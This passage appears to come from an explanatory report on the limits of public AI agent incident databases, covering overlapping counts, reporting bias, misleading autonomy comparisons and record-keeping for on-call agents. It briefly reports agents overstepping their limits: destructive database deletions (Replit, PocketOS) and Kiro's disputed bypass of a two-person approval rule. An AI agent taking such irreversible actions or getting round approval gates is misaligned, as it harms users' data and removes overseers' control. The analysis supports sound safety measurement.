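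These totals should not be added together, because the collections overlap. Cyera drew on the AI Incident Database, and several collections used GitHub, where a single issue could end up in three of them. The Replit deletion appears in both the AI Incident Database and Kumar and colleagues' registry.

Errors spread from one collection to another along with the cases, so a disputed detail that appears in three collections may come from one unconfirmed source. Cyera's article says that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, but the company's founder had announced a month before the article that the data was back. Wang and colleagues write that Kiro bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes, although press accounts say that the engineers didn't need a second approval.

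### Why 3.3% is not a failure rate

Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed 547 failures among 16,586 issues:

547 ÷ 16,586 ≈ 3.3%

The 16,586 issues are complaints and requests, and someone whose agent worked properly usually has no reason to file either, so the 547 failures among them don't mean that a coding agent causes harm about once in 30 uses. The failures' share of issues can even rise while agents stay equally safe. If a vendor fixed enough ordinary bugs to halve the other 16,039 issues, the 547 failures would make up 6.4% of the total.

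To get a failure rate, a researcher would need two more numbers. Let N be the number of reported failures, s the share of all failures that users report, and A the number of tasks that agents carried out. The rate is

r = N ÷ (s × A)

Only N is known. The table shows the result for several invented values of the other two.

| Tasks carried out | Share of failures reported | Total failures | Failure rate |
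|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50% | 1,094 | 1 in 900 |
| 1 million | 1% | 54,700 | 1 in 18 |
| 100 million | 50% | 1,094 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 100 million | 1% | 54,700 | 1 in 1,800 |

All four rows are consistent with 547 reported failures, yet the highest rate is 5,000 times the lowest.

Even the number of incidents, N, is uncertain, because search filters miss cases. Wang and colleagues selected 695 incidents from two databases, then checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records their search had left out and found that 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or about a third as many as it found.

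The share that people report, s, also varies with the kind of failure. A company that recovers quietly from a bad deletion has little reason to publish it, but newspapers will repeat the story of a founder who loses a database in nine seconds. Some users never notice the harm, so they can't report it. The user had noticed the damage immediately in 83% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell, so this figure is probably too high for agent failures in general.

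Comparing databases doesn't solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues took 20 incidents from one database and 16 from another, all with "agent" in the title, and found only six in both. If each database had chosen independently from the same pool of incidents, the pool would contain about

20 × 16 ÷ 6 ≈ 53

incidents, of which the two databases found 30. However, both depend on public reporting. A famous case is likely to be in both and an unpublished one in neither, so the real number could be far higher. Kumar and colleagues make the same point about their own registry: duplicates can't reveal how many events nobody disclosed.

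Trends are just as hard to interpret. Cyera reports a sharp increase in cases from December 2025 and connects it to the spread of coding agents. If ten times as many people use agents, the number of reports can rise even if each agent becomes safer.

### A misleading pattern in autonomy levels

In Kumar and colleagues' registry, among records where a generative AI agent had acted, 8% of those about agents that needed approval involved real harm, compared with 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. Kumar and colleagues warn that this difference doesn't measure the effect of autonomy. The two groups also differ in how many of their records are security flaws or demonstrations that researchers disclosed, which almost never harm anyone. These make up 23 of the 25 records about agents that needed approval, but only 26 of the 59 about fully autonomous agents.

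If we look only at failures without an attacker, the pattern disappears:

| Autonomy | Failures without an attacker | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 4 | 4 |
| Needs approval | 1 | 1 |
| Partly autonomous | 17 | 16 |
| Fully autonomous | 16 | 13 |

This doesn't show that autonomy is harmless. Accidents usually become public because they hurt someone, so nearly every record involves harm, whatever the agent's level of autonomy. The records also include only one case of an agent that needed approval, which is far too few for a comparison.

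The collections are much more useful for deciding what to test. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 safety tests for agents, and found that every test involves an attacker. The tests therefore don't check whether an agent might cause damage without one, for example by deleting a database while trying to fix a login problem.

### On-call agents and the missing records

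Nobody has published a count of cases involving on-call agents. Al Hasan and Biswas have no category for incident response. Kumar and colleagues have a label for autonomous operations systems but don't break down their main results by it. The closest example to an on-call case that Halamish and Tokarev describe is the Kiro outage, but Kiro is a coding agent. The number of public cases is therefore probably very small.

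The public records also leave out the deployment choices that matter most. Kumar and colleagues found that the sources for 390 of their 487 records don't include whether any safeguard worked, and they couldn't establish the agent's level of tool access for any of the records. Wang and colleagues found that reports rarely document what needed approval or how much the agent was allowed to do. As a result, nobody can use the collections to calculate how much a narrower credential or an approval gate reduces harm.

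A company that runs an on-call agent could keep a better record. For every action, it would note what the agent did, at which autonomy level, whether a safeguard intervened, and whether the action did harm by a definition fixed in advance. It would keep the same record for its engineers. Suppose that one quarter looks like this, with invented numbers:

| Action | Harmful actions by the agent | Harmful actions by engineers |
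|---|---|---|
| Restarts | 8 of 4,000 (0.20%) | 2 of 2,000 (0.10%) |
| Rollbacks | 6 of 200 (3.0%) | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) |
| Total | 14 of 4,200 (0.33%) | 22 of 3,000 (0.73%) |

The agent does worse than the engineers at both restarts and rollbacks, even though it does harm less than half as often overall. Its overall rate is lower only because nearly all its actions are restarts, which are safer than rollbacks whoever performs them. The company would also need more than one quarter of data. At the engineers' rates, the agent would have caused about four harmful restarts and four harmful rollbacks, so its eight and six could partly be bad luck. If engineers take over the hardest incidents, comparing restarts and rollbacks separately is still unfair to them, unless the company assigns comparable incidents at random.

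Companies may be unwilling to publish such records under their own names. Aviation has addressed this with a voluntary, confidential reporting system run by NASA. The non-profit MITRE has opened a confidential site for AI incidents, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, though it concentrates on malicious acts such as tampering with models. Confidentiality would bring in more cases but not the number of harmless actions, and NASA states that its reports can't show how often problems occur. For on-call agents, companies could also share the number of harmless actions, because a gateway such as Google's Actus receives every proposed change and can count both those it refuses and those it carries out.
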